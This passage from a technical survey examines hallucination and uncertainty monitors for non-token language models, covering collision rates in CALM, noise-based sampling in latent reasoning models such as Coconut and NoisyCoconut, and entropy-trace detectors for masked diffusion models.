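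Like semantic entropy, the collision rate describes the model's uncertainty at one point and doesn't depend on which draw the system delivers. To score the delivered chunk, an operator can count how many of the other draws match it. In the example, if the system delivers the most common chunk, four of the other seven draws match, which gives an estimated probability of 0.57. If it delivers the chunk that appeared once, none match.

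Multiplying such estimates over all the chunks in an answer would give an infinite perplexity for most long answers, because a single chunk without a match makes the product zero. A chunk with a probability of 0.1 has no match among seven other draws 48% of the time.

### How often chunks match in practice

The example with 11 matching pairs describes an unusually predictable position. The small CALM model had a score of 0.0125 for four-token sequences. If its draws matched each other about as often as they matched the real text, its average collision probability for a whole chunk was also about 0.0125. Eight draws would then contain 0.35 matching pairs on average, and at least 65% of positions would have none, so a monitor would give all those positions the same score.

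Larger models and questions with short, definite answers should produce more matches. An operator can also compare only the first token or two of each chunk. The small model's score for single tokens was 0.22, which would correspond to about six matching pairs out of 28. But shorter comparisons lose information, because two chunks may start with the same word and then give different years.

### Paraphrases and repeated errors

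The collision rate counts any difference in wording as disagreement. Suppose a model always gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but half of its draws begin "It opened in" and the other half "The bridge opened". The collision probability is 0.5, the same as for a model that always uses one wording but is split evenly between two years. If the first model used four equally likely wordings, the probability would fall to 0.25, even though its answer would still always be 1932.

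This problem is worse for chunks than for whole answers. The monitor can't sort chunks by meaning, as semantic entropy does with answers, because a four-token chunk often ends before the fact appears. The same date may also fall in the second chunk in one wording and the third in another. The counting version of semantic entropy avoids this problem and works on CALM without changes, but each sample must then be a full answer.

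A high collision rate doesn't mean the text is true, either, because the model may repeat the same error in every draw. Semantic entropy has the same limitation. Even when the model is unsure and makes an error, the draws may disagree in only one chunk. Once the text contains a wrong year, for example, all the draws for the next chunk start from that year and may agree completely, so averaging the collision rate over a long answer could hide the one chunk where the model was unsure.

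Using the lowest collision rate in the answer would cause the opposite problem, since the lowest value may come from a place where many wordings are possible. Examining only chunks that contain names, dates or numbers would probably work better.

### Sampling at a chosen temperature

Consistency monitors depend on temperature because a lower temperature makes answers vary less. An ordinary model divides its logits by the temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. CALM has no chunk probabilities to raise to a power, and its ordinary draws correspond to a temperature of 1.

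Shao and colleagues lower the temperature by rejecting some draws. At $T = 1/2$, the probabilities have to be proportional to $P(x)^2$, which is the chance of drawing $x$ twice in a row. The sampler therefore draws two chunks, keeps the chunk if they match, and otherwise discards both and starts again. If three chunks have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T = 1/3$, three draws have to match.

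Other temperatures need a second stage. At $T = 0.4$, the power is 2.5, so two draws must match to produce a candidate, which the second stage then accepts with probability $P(x)^{0.5}$. To do this without knowing $P(x)$, the sampler keeps drawing and accepts the candidate once a draw matches it. After the $i$-th mismatch, it abandons the candidate and starts over with probability $0.5/i$. Shao and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the right distribution for any temperature between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover temperatures above 1, so an operator can't use it to make samples more varied.

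The drawback is the number of draws. For temperatures of the form $T = 1/n$, the average number of calls to the head and decoder is:

$$\frac{n}{\sum_x P(x)^n}$$

At $T = 1/2$, the denominator is the collision probability. If it is 0.46, the sampler needs about four calls per chunk on average. If it is 0.01, as with 100 equally likely chunks, the sampler needs 200 calls on average, and at $T = 1/3$ it would need 30,000 for the same chunks. The calls can run in parallel, but the method needs the most calls where the model is least certain. A long run of rejected pairs is therefore a rough sign of uncertainty, which a monitor could record without extra draws.

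Shao and colleagues also offer a batch method that takes less computation. It draws a fixed number of chunks and reuses them in every possible combination. At $T = 1/2$, the earlier batch with counts of 5, 2 and 1 contains ten matching pairs of the first chunk and one of the second, so the sampler outputs the first with probability 10/11 and the second with probability 1/11. If no chunk appears twice, it picks one of the draws at random.

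This method is biased for any finite batch, but the bias disappears as the batch grows. With a collision probability of 0.01, at least 72% of eight-draw batches contain no match, so the sampler usually returns an ordinary temperature-1 draw. Batch size can therefore matter more than the temperature setting. Shao and colleagues compared CALM at a temperature of 1/3 with a Transformer that had almost the same BrierLM. CALM needed a batch of about 100 to match the Transformer's accuracy and variety when the Transformer's temperature was 0.6, and about 200 when it was 0.5.

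An operator has to set the alarm threshold with the same temperature and batch size that the monitor will use. The three chunks above have a collision probability of 0.46 at temperature 1 and 0.65 at temperature 1/2, although the model is the same. Each sample also needs its own batch, because two outputs from the same batch match more often than independent ones. The simplest option is to deliver text at whatever temperature suits the users and run the monitor on ordinary temperature-1 draws.

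Reducing the noise that enters the head would be much faster, but the resulting distribution wouldn't correspond to an exact temperature. In their earlier image model, Shao and colleagues found that scaling the noise directly corrupted the images, so they had to scale only one of the noise's three effects on the network. They leave noise scaling in CALM to future work.

### Successors in 2026

Several newer models differ from CALM in ways that would affect a collision monitor. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a model that predicts the embedding of one token at a time and then picks the nearest token in the vocabulary. If its output varies between runs, a monitor could compare single tokens, which match more often than four-token chunks.

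In *Cola2* (2026), each vector covers a variable number of tokens, and the decoder first predicts how many. Two draws may therefore have different lengths, so a monitor would have to compare a fixed number of tokens from each. *AudioCALM* (2026) extends vector-by-vector generation to sound, where testing whether two draws match exactly isn't useful. A monitor for speech might compare transcripts instead.

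Both models generate vectors by flow matching, which turns noise into a vector over several steps. When Shao and colleagues tried a flow-matching head in CALM, it came close to its best quality within four steps. Each redraw still takes more computation than with the energy-trained head, which needs only one pass.

Other researchers have used a squared-error score of the Brier type to train continuous flow models (*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, 2026). This could change how good the models' probabilities are, but it doesn't provide a monitor.

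Nobody appears to have published a test of the collision rate as a hallucination detector, on CALM or any of its successors. Shao and colleagues use it only to measure how varied CALM's output is. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* contains the nearest published proposal, which is to estimate next-token entropy from repeated samples, but it was meant for token-based models with hidden probabilities. A proper test would need a CALM-type model that can answer questions, along with labels showing which answers are false. Shao and colleagues trained their models on general text and evaluated them on how well they predict Wikipedia articles.

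## Latent reasoning models: making samples where decoding is deterministic

CALM draws new random noise for every chunk it writes, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Many latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate work in hidden vectors, have no such randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same vectors. An operator who wants to compare several lines of reasoning must first make them differ, and the method affects what it means when they agree.

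### How Coconut reasons

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the embedding of each token it picks becomes its next input. While Coconut reasons, it skips the tokens and uses its last hidden state as the next input. With $x$ as the prompt and $f$ as the Transformer, each new vector is:

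$$h_{t+1} = f(x, h_1, \dots, h_t)$$

This formula is deterministic. After a fixed number of vectors, the model goes back to writing tokens, and token probabilities are available again. An operator could apply the softmax to the hidden states before that, but Hao and colleagues do this only to inspect the model, because the vectors don't have to correspond to any token.

Coconut first trains on written solutions. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, starting from the beginning. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the final version uses six vectors. Built on GPT-2, it solved 34.1% of the problems, compared with 42.9% for a version that writes out its reasoning and 16.5% for one that answers directly. On ProsQA, a logic task that requires planning, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

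One vector can represent several possible next steps. In a ProsQA example, Hao and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after the first vector and had the model continue in words. The most likely next concept had a probability of only 0.33. When they interrupted after the second vector instead, a concept on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. The reasoning can therefore contain uncertainty even though it never varies between runs. Measuring that uncertainty this way requires access to the model. Early uncertainty may also be normal even when the final answer is right.

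### Why resampling the answer isn't enough

An operator can still sample the answer tokens at temperature 1, but every sample then follows the same reasoning. For a model that writes its reasoning $r$ in tokens, the probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

For Coconut, the sum has a single term, $p(a \mid x, h_{1:T})$, where $h_{1:T}$ is the one chain of vectors that the prompt produces.

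Self-consistency depends on reasoning that varies between samples, because different routes often lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. If a token-based model misreads a word problem in 30% of its attempts, about three of ten samples give a different answer from the rest. Coconut misreads the problem either every time or never. If it misreads the problem and gives the resulting wrong number a probability of 0.98, all ten samples agree on that number 82% of the time, in which case the semantic entropy is zero.

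A text-only user can still estimate the answer's probability by resampling, while an operator with access to the model can read it directly. Hao and colleagues always picked the most probable token, so even the answer never varied in their experiments.

### Dropout and added noise

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, You, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make the vectors vary. They designed both methods to solve more problems by trying several paths, not as monitors.

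The first is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and normally serves only in training. You and colleagues leave it on while the model reasons. Each path $n$ uses its own randomly thinned parameters $\theta^{(n)}$:

$$h_{t+1}^{(n)} = f_{\theta^{(n)}}\big(x, h_{1:t}^{(n)}\big)$$

The second method adds Gaussian noise to every vector before the model continues from it:

$$\tilde h_t^{(n)} = h_t^{(n)} + \epsilon_t^{(n)}, \qquad \epsilon_t^{(n)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

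They tested both methods on Coconut and CODI, two GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and six vectors each, and on CoLaR, which uses Llama-3.2-1B. The April 2026 revision also covers Latent-SFT, another Llama-3.2-1B model, and Render-of-Thought (RoT), with 2 or 4 billion parameters.

The right settings depend heavily on the model. You et al. searched for the dropout rates and noise levels ($\sigma$) that solved the most problems within 64 paths. For the GPT-2 models, they recommend a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.3 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 to 0.7. For the Llama models, they recommend 0.01 to 0.03 for both, so the recommended $\sigma$ for GPT-2 is at least 16 times as large.

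Dropout also shifts the vectors in particular directions, while Gaussian noise spreads them evenly around the undisturbed vector. In an easy problem that You and colleagues plotted, heavy dropout moved paths away from the correct answer, but noise mostly left them close to it. In a hard problem, the larger shifts from dropout reached the correct answer more often. A monitor based on heavy dropout might therefore raise false alarms on easy questions, and the settings that solve the most problems may not be the best for detecting errors.

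### Solving more problems with more paths

You et al. measure success mainly by the solved-at-N rate, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. The table shows their results with dropout. MultiArith contains multi-step arithmetic problems, and MATH500 contains harder math problems.

| Model | Dataset | One undisturbed path | Solved at 8 | Solved at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
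| Latent-SFT | GSM8K | 44.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Latent-SFT | MultiArith | 93.4% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| RoT-4B | GSM8K | 37.5% | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| RoT-4B | MATH500 | 20.3% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| RoT-2B | GSM8K | 23.3% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

This rate can't serve as a monitor because computing it requires the correct answers. If one path gives the right number and 15 give wrong ones, the problem counts as solved, but a user without the answer key wouldn't know which number to trust. Adding paths can raise the rate but never lower it, even if nearly all the new paths are wrong.

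The rate shows whether the disturbance can lead to correct answers that the model would otherwise miss. The disturbance often did this for Latent-SFT on GSM8K but rarely for RoT. The RoT figures don't show whether its paths mostly made the same mistakes or different ones, and a monitor would need that information.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured in *GTS* how far disturbed reasoning shifts the answer. For each GSM8K problem, they ran 32 disturbed paths and compared the distribution over the first answer token with the one after undisturbed reasoning. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Coconut's average divergence was 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.28 at 0.5. Ordinary sampling of a comparable GPT-2 model's written reasoning gave 0.29.

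Mild dropout hardly changed Coconut's answers. Strong dropout changed them about as much as ordinary sampling did, but mostly for the worse. On average, even the best of the 32 paths gave the correct answer lower odds than reasoning without dropout did. A monitor could have the same problem. The paths might agree on almost everything when dropout is low, and disagree when it is high because the reasoning has broken down.

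Wang and colleagues propose adding a small network that takes each hidden state and predicts the mean and spread of the disturbance for that step. They train it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers, and keep the reasoning model fixed. With more than a few paths, this sampler solved more problems than dropout or fixed noise on both models they tested. It also provides an explicit distribution, so an operator can compute the probability density of each disturbance. But its training pushes paths toward correct answers and isn't designed to represent the original model's uncertainty, so agreement between paths could reflect what the sampler has learned as much as the model's confidence.

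### Majority voting and a latent reward model

You et al. compared majority voting with a learned scorer called LatentRM (latent reward model) for choosing an answer without the answer key. LatentRM is a copy of Coconut with an extra output that scores each vector in a path. The system adds up each path's scores and returns the answer from the path with the highest total.

LatentRM was trained on eight dropout paths for each problem. The training data included, for every vector in each path, how many of 128 random completions from that vector reached the correct answer. With six vectors per path, this takes 6,144 completions per problem. LatentRM learned from this data to rank the eight paths at each step.

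The table shows the accuracy of the delivered answers. GSM8K-Hard contains the same kind of problems with larger numbers.

| How the system chooses the answer | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One undisturbed path | 34.0% | 7.0% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% | 6.1% |
| Highest LatentRM score | 35.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest score from an untrained scorer | 28.9% | 5.8% |

The last three rows use eight paths according to the paper's text, although the table's caption gives 32. Majority voting did slightly worse than running the model once without disturbance. The untrained scorer probably chooses almost at random, so its 28.9% should be close to the accuracy of a single disturbed path. Dropout would then lower accuracy by about five percentage points, and voting would fall slightly short because it recovers most of that loss but not all of it.

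LatentRM did better, but it often failed to select a correct path when one was available. In a separate test with four paths per problem, at least one path was correct for 46.7% of GSM8K problems, while the path LatentRM selected was correct for 34.5%.

LatentRM also isn't a ready-made monitor. During training, its scores $r_t^{(n)}$ pass through a softmax over the $N$ paths for the same problem:

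$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(r_t^{(m)})}$$

Adding 5 to every path's score for one problem leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training therefore does nothing to make a score of 3 mean the same thing on two different problems, which an alarm threshold requires. You et al. also left out training problems where all the paths were right or all were wrong, and a monitor would have to tell these two cases apart.

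They tried a simpler version that learns to predict success for each vector separately. It chose slightly worse answers, with 33.5% correct on GSM8K, but its scores would probably be easier to compare between problems. They didn't test either version as an alarm.

### NoisyCoconut: answering only when the paths agree

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, do use disturbed paths to decide when a system should abstain. They apply Coconut's loop to ordinary language models, without training them to reason in vectors. The method has four steps:

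1. The model processes the question, and the system takes its last hidden state.
2. The system adds Gaussian noise with 0.2 times the length of that vector.
3. The model feeds its hidden states back for at most eight steps and then writes an answer.
4. After five such paths, the system counts how many answers match and abstains if too few do.

Jerge and Evans chose the noise level by measuring accuracy with noise from 0 to 50 times the vector's length. At 0.2 times the length, accuracy was within 2% to 5% of its level without noise. They then tested five models on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, a variant called GSM-Symbolic, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

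The table shows the GSM8K results. Its two AUROC columns are calculated from Jerge and Evans's counts of correct and incorrect answers at each level of agreement.

| Model | Accuracy of one undisturbed answer | Accuracy when all five agree | Answer rate | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 91.3% | 51.4% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% | 93.6% | 31.1% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
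| Mixtral | 69.5% | 93.0% | 47.0% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.5% | 95.1% | 53.2% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 95.2% | 31.4% | 0.87 | 0.71 |

On GSM8K, all five models exceeded 90% accuracy when the system answered only in unanimous cases, but it left roughly half to two-thirds of the questions unanswered. The true answer rates may be somewhat higher, because the counts for each model add up to only 800 or 900 questions. Using those totals, the rates would range from 38.9% to 59.1%.

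Agreement between paths barely predicted correctness for gpt-oss-20B on MMLU. When all five paths agreed, 39.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 36.8% for a single undisturbed answer. The set-up may be the cause, since the same model had the best single-answer accuracy on both mathematics sets. Feeding back its final hidden state produced garbled output, so Jerge and Evans used the hidden state from its first layer instead. The model may also have repeated the same errors across paths, which agreement can't detect.

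The answers in these tests were numbers or option letters, which a program can compare exactly. Longer answers would have to be compared by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The results also don't show how well the method works on a model such as Coconut, which has learned to use its vectors.

### Was the noise responsible?

Jerge and Evans don't compare their method with ordinary self-consistency, in which the same model writes five solutions without the latent loop. The closest comparison is a test of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where one undisturbed path solved 71.0% of the problems, five paths with zero noise solved 76.4%, and five with the usual noise solved 78.2%.

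The middle figure is surprising because, with no noise and deterministic writing, the five paths would be identical and a vote between them couldn't raise accuracy. Something else must have varied, most likely the tokens sampled when the model wrote its solution. Two sample outputs in the paper contain full written working, which leaves plenty of room for such variation.

Five paths take about the same computation with noise as without it. Three-quarters of the improvement came without noise, and the remaining 1.8 percentage points, about 16 problems out of 900, could easily be chance. The test also measures only the accuracy of the chosen answer, not how well agreement separates correct answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear whether injecting noise makes a better monitor than sampling written solutions five times.

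At some levels, the noise made models given English questions switch partly or wholly to Chinese, which ordinary sampling rarely does. In one popcorn-counting problem, the Chinese solution reached the correct answer of 285, while an English one contained an arithmetic error and gave 247. Jerge and Evans found no way to predict when such a switch would help.

### What agreement under injected noise measures

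Agreement between ordinary samples at temperature 1 estimates the probability the model assigns to an answer, whereas agreement under injected noise measures how stable the answer is against a disturbance the experimenter chose.

Suppose a model answers A if one number in its final vector is positive and B if it is negative. If that number is 1 for a particular question and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that all five paths give A is 89%. It falls to 42% with a standard deviation of 1 and to 16% with a standard deviation of 2. Only the noise differs between the three cases, so none of these percentages is the model's own confidence.

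Dropout has a somewhat better theoretical basis, because under certain assumptions the thinned networks approximate a sample of the models that would fit the training data. But that interpretation normally requires training the network with the same kind of dropout. You et al. instead chose the dropout rate that solved the most problems within 64 paths, which doesn't ensure that the resulting spread matches the model's uncertainty.

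The effect of noise also depends on how the model passes vectors from step to step. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) analyse this in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. In their account of written reasoning, a disturbance too small to change the picked token disappears, because the next step starts from the token. A latent model carries the disturbance forward. If each step multiplies the existing error by $L$ and adds new noise with an expected squared length of $s^2$, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is:

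$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e_M\rVert^2 = s^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

After six steps, this is $2.6s^2$ if $L$ is 0.8 and $18s^2$ if $L$ is 1.2. Two models could therefore show very different agreement under the same noise even if they are right equally often.

High agreement can even mean that the model hardly uses its vectors. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason with five Coconut vectors, then swapped the vectors between unrelated MMLU questions. The swap changed only 8% to 23% of the answers. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning instead reduced its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

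If swapping in vectors from another question rarely changes the answer, adding a little noise probably won't either, and five paths could agree on true and false answers alike. In some latent models, the vectors clearly matter. When Hao and colleagues replaced Coconut's vectors with a fixed pause token, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34.1% to 24.1%. An operator can run the swap test before relying on agreement, and should use labelled questions to choose the noise level at which agreement best separates right from wrong answers.

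### Samples from mixed token embeddings

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, offers a more natural source of randomness. It also reasons in vectors, but it builds each one from the model's token probabilities. Where an ordinary model would pick one token, Soft Thinking averages the embeddings $e_i$ of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

$$s = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

The model takes this "soft token" as its next input. Soft Thinking works with existing models because the input is still a mixture of embeddings the model already has. In its basic form, though, it is as deterministic as Coconut. It also explores fewer alternatives than the mixing suggests. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that the most probable token dominates the reasoning and that lines of thought starting from other tokens usually end at the next step.

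The same study introduced a random version, Stochastic Soft Thinking. In its main form, it adds a random number $g_i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each log-probability before computing the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, and $\tau$ is 1. The weights become 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04, so the second token has slightly more influence than the first. As $\tau$ approaches 0, one token gets all the weight, and each token is selected with its original probability, as in ordinary token sampling.

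*SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes another version, which draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. On average, the weights equal the model's token probabilities, and a setting $\alpha$ controls how much they vary.

In both versions, how much the draws vary depends on the model's token probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.999, nearly every draw gives it almost all the weight. If several tokens are about equally likely, the draws differ widely. Disagreement between the resulting answers should therefore reflect the model's uncertainty better than disagreement produced by fixed Gaussian noise. The operator still has to choose $\tau$ or $\alpha$, but both versions have ordinary sampling as a limit, which provides a reference point that Gaussian noise lacks.

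These paths can also have a computable probability. According to *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), SofT-GRPO assigns a likelihood to the Gumbel variables behind each soft token and uses it to train the model by reinforcement learning. It can do this because the model computes token probabilities at every reasoning step, so the approach suits an operator who runs such a model. It doesn't carry over directly to Coconut, whose vectors are not mixtures of token embeddings.

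Even for an operator who has these probabilities, flagging reasoning with many uncertain steps is probably a poor substitute for sampling. *ThinkRouter* (2026) counted the steps at which the probability of the most likely token fell below a cut-off. In most cases, reasoning that led to a wrong answer contained fewer such steps than reasoning that led to a correct one, especially for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.9. A monitor that treats confident reasoning as safe would therefore often rank wrong answers as safer than correct ones.

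## Diffusion text generators: denoising steps and repeated seeds

Diffusion text generators also pass through many intermediate states, but at each step they revise the whole text instead of extending it. Masked diffusion models compute token probabilities throughout this process, and since late 2025 researchers have built detectors that track how those probabilities change. Embedding-space models work with vectors, so whether a monitor can track token probabilities depends on the model's design. A good monitor would be useful here because Guo and Tan found that current masked diffusion models hallucinate more than token-based models of comparable architecture, size and pretrained weights.

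### One entropy for every position and step

A masked diffusion model starts with a fixed number of masked positions. At each step, it outputs a distribution over tokens for every position. In the most common setting, it keeps the new tokens predicted with the highest confidence, masks the rest again, and repeats until no masks remain.

A monitor can compute the token entropy of each distribution and enter it in a table with one row per position and one column per step. In this made-up example, a model writes "It opened in 1932" in four steps, keeping one token at each:

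| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | 0.2 (kept) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| opened | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 (kept) | 0.0 |
| in | 0.3 (kept) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1932 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 (kept) |

The model generates the year last, and its uncertainty is still high when it does. With 128 positions and 128 steps, the table has 16,384 entries, most of them unrelated to whether the answer is true. The detectors differ mainly in which entries they use.

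### Selecting steps and removing padding

In *TraceDet*, Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to pick out the informative denoising steps. They had noticed that some false answers alternate between true and false content, some go through several contradictory guesses, and others keep the same error throughout.

In TraceDet, a small Transformer reads the columns of the table and gives each step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of selection. The detector blanks out the steps it doesn't select, and a classifier predicts from the rest whether the answer is false. The training data contain labels for the answers but not for the steps, so the loss adds a penalty for selecting too much:

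$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta\sum_i\left[p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{\tau} + (1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-\tau}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\tau$ is the share of steps the detector should keep by default. If $\tau$ is 0.25, a step with a selection probability of 0.25 adds no penalty and one with 0.9 adds 0.95. The detector therefore learns to favour a step only if doing so improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty. TraceDet worked best when $\tau$ was between 0.2 and 0.3.

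Chang and colleagues tested TraceDet on two open masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct. Averaging all the entropies without any training gave a mean AUROC of 0.628 on LLaDA and 0.653 on Dream. A similar trained network that used every step reached 0.691 and 0.784, and selecting steps raised these scores to 0.720 and 0.808. Training on the denoising path therefore helped considerably more than selecting steps from it.

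TraceDet doesn't remove padding. The output has a fixed length, so a short answer leaves many positions with only end-of-text markers. If the four-word answer above were part of a 64-position output and the padding had zero entropy, the average over the whole table would fall from 0.54 to 0.03.

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ignores the padding and reduces each column to three numbers: the mean entropy, the maximum and the mean of the few highest values. One network is trained only on correct answers to estimate these numbers from the question and the step number. A second network uses the observed values, the estimated values and the changes from step to step to predict whether the answer is false.

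The highest entropies tend to fall smoothly over the denoising steps when an answer is correct, but often stall or rise again near the end when it is false. When asked who had a 1970s hit with "Kiss You All Over", a model wrongly named the Village People, and its entropy rose again in the late steps. The expected path depends on the kind of question, because entropy falls faster for some kinds than for others.

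On TriviaQA with LLaDA and 128 denoising steps, removing the padding filter lowered DynHD's AUROC from 0.866 to 0.748, close to TraceDet's 0.739. Much of DynHD's advantage over TraceDet may therefore come from ignoring empty positions. Its learned treatment of the denoising path also matters, since replacing it with a simple average reduced the AUROC to 0.573.

### Entropy when the model commits to a token

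Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, propose a score that needs no training. They divided the positions at each step into those still masked, those the model was committing to and those it had already filled. In the late steps, entropy at the positions the model was committing to separated false answers from correct ones best. TRE, short for "temporal-weighted revealing entropy", adds up these entropies and gives later steps more weight:

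$$\mathrm{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in G_t}H_t(i)$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $G_t$ is the set of positions the model commits to at step $t$, and $H_t(i)$ is the entropy at position $i$. In the example, the score is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.75. If the entropy for the year had been 0.1 instead of 1.5, the score would have been 0.35.

The choice of positions accounts for nearly all of the benefit. On LLaDA with 128 steps, TRE had an AUROC of 0.822 on TriviaQA, while a score based on all positions had 0.640. Giving every step the same weight lowered TRE's AUROC by only 0.011. The drop is probably small because a model that fills in its most confident tokens first already leaves the uncertain ones until late.

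Because TRE is a sum, an answer with ten mildly uncertain tokens can score higher than one with a single very uncertain date. Weng and colleagues intend this, because they want the score to reflect how much uncertain content the model commits to. An operator whose system writes both one-line answers and long reports would probably need a different threshold for each.

### Following several positions together

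Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeMTS* that earlier detectors lose information by summarizing the table too early. In some false answers, a few tokens stay uncertain while the rest settle. In others, one unstable token disturbs the tokens that depend on it. A detector can pick up these patterns only if it follows several positions over time, so *DeMTS* treats the table as a multivariate time series, a set of quantities measured together at successive moments.

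A token position doesn't work well as one of these quantities, because the fourth token may be a year in one answer and a preposition in the next. DeMTS therefore learns 32 or 48 new variables and distributes each token's signal among them, based on the token's entropy, position and contextual embedding (a vector from inside the diffusion model). Extra terms in the training loss penalize regroupings that smooth out or reverse changes in entropy. One attention layer then relates the variables to each other at each step, with more influence in the late, less noisy steps. Another layer follows each variable over time.

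DeMTS also rescales the entropies within each step by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the general decline that occurs in every answer. In the example, the year's entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.5, but its rescaled value is about 1.7 at both the first and the last step. Rescaling also removes information about the overall level. If the last column were 0, 0, 0 and 0.015, the year's rescaled value would still be about 1.7. Rescaling still helped, since using raw entropies lowered the average AUROC on LLaDA from 0.873 to 0.835.

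Zhang and colleagues also describe two related detectors. TDGNet represents the tokens as a graph that changes during denoising, and HIVE selects evidence from the model's hidden states.

### How repeated sampling compared

All four detector papers use TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA. The first three result columns in the table below show AUROC on LLaDA with 128 steps. The last two show averages over all three datasets with both 64 and 128 steps. Length-normalized entropy averages token entropy, lexical similarity compares the wording of several answers, and EigenScore compares their hidden states.

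| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | LLaDA average | Dream average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.656 | 0.549 | – |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.578 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.689 | 0.576 | 0.441 | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.625 | 0.642 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.665 |
| EigenScore | 0.692 | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.698 |
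| TraceDet | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.772 | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| TRE | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DynHD | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.874 |

Semantic entropy did reasonably well on TriviaQA but scored below chance on CommonsenseQA. Qian and colleagues point out that models are often confident but wrong on multiple-choice questions. Comparing answers by meaning may also work poorly for such questions. Answers such as "A. constellation" and "E. solar system" clearly differ in wording, but an entailment classifier may be less reliable at judging whether they mean the same thing. On Dream, lexical similarity reached 0.773 on CommonsenseQA, while semantic entropy reached only 0.514 with the same number of steps.

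The differences between the four detectors are less certain than they appear in the table. The papers give identical figures for the older methods, so the figures in the later papers were apparently copied from TraceDet rather than measured again. But the test conditions differed. Qian and colleagues labeled answers with GPT-4o-mini and used 300 test questions per dataset, whereas Chang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and 200 questions. Chang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B agreed with human judgments on 90% of TriviaQA answers and 84% of HotpotQA answers, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

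Small test sets add uncertainty. With 200 answers, half of them false, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.026, which is about the size of DeMTS's lead over DynHD on TriviaQA. DynHD, TRE and DeMTS also share three authors, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. The large gap between them and repeated sampling is harder to explain by chance, although rerunning the sampling methods on the same answers would make the comparison more convincing.

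For an operator without labelled answers, TRE may be the best of the four. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.735 for DeMTS, 0.729 for DynHD and 0.663 for TraceDet. TRE needs no training data, and its average AUROC was above 0.8 on both LLaDA and Dream.

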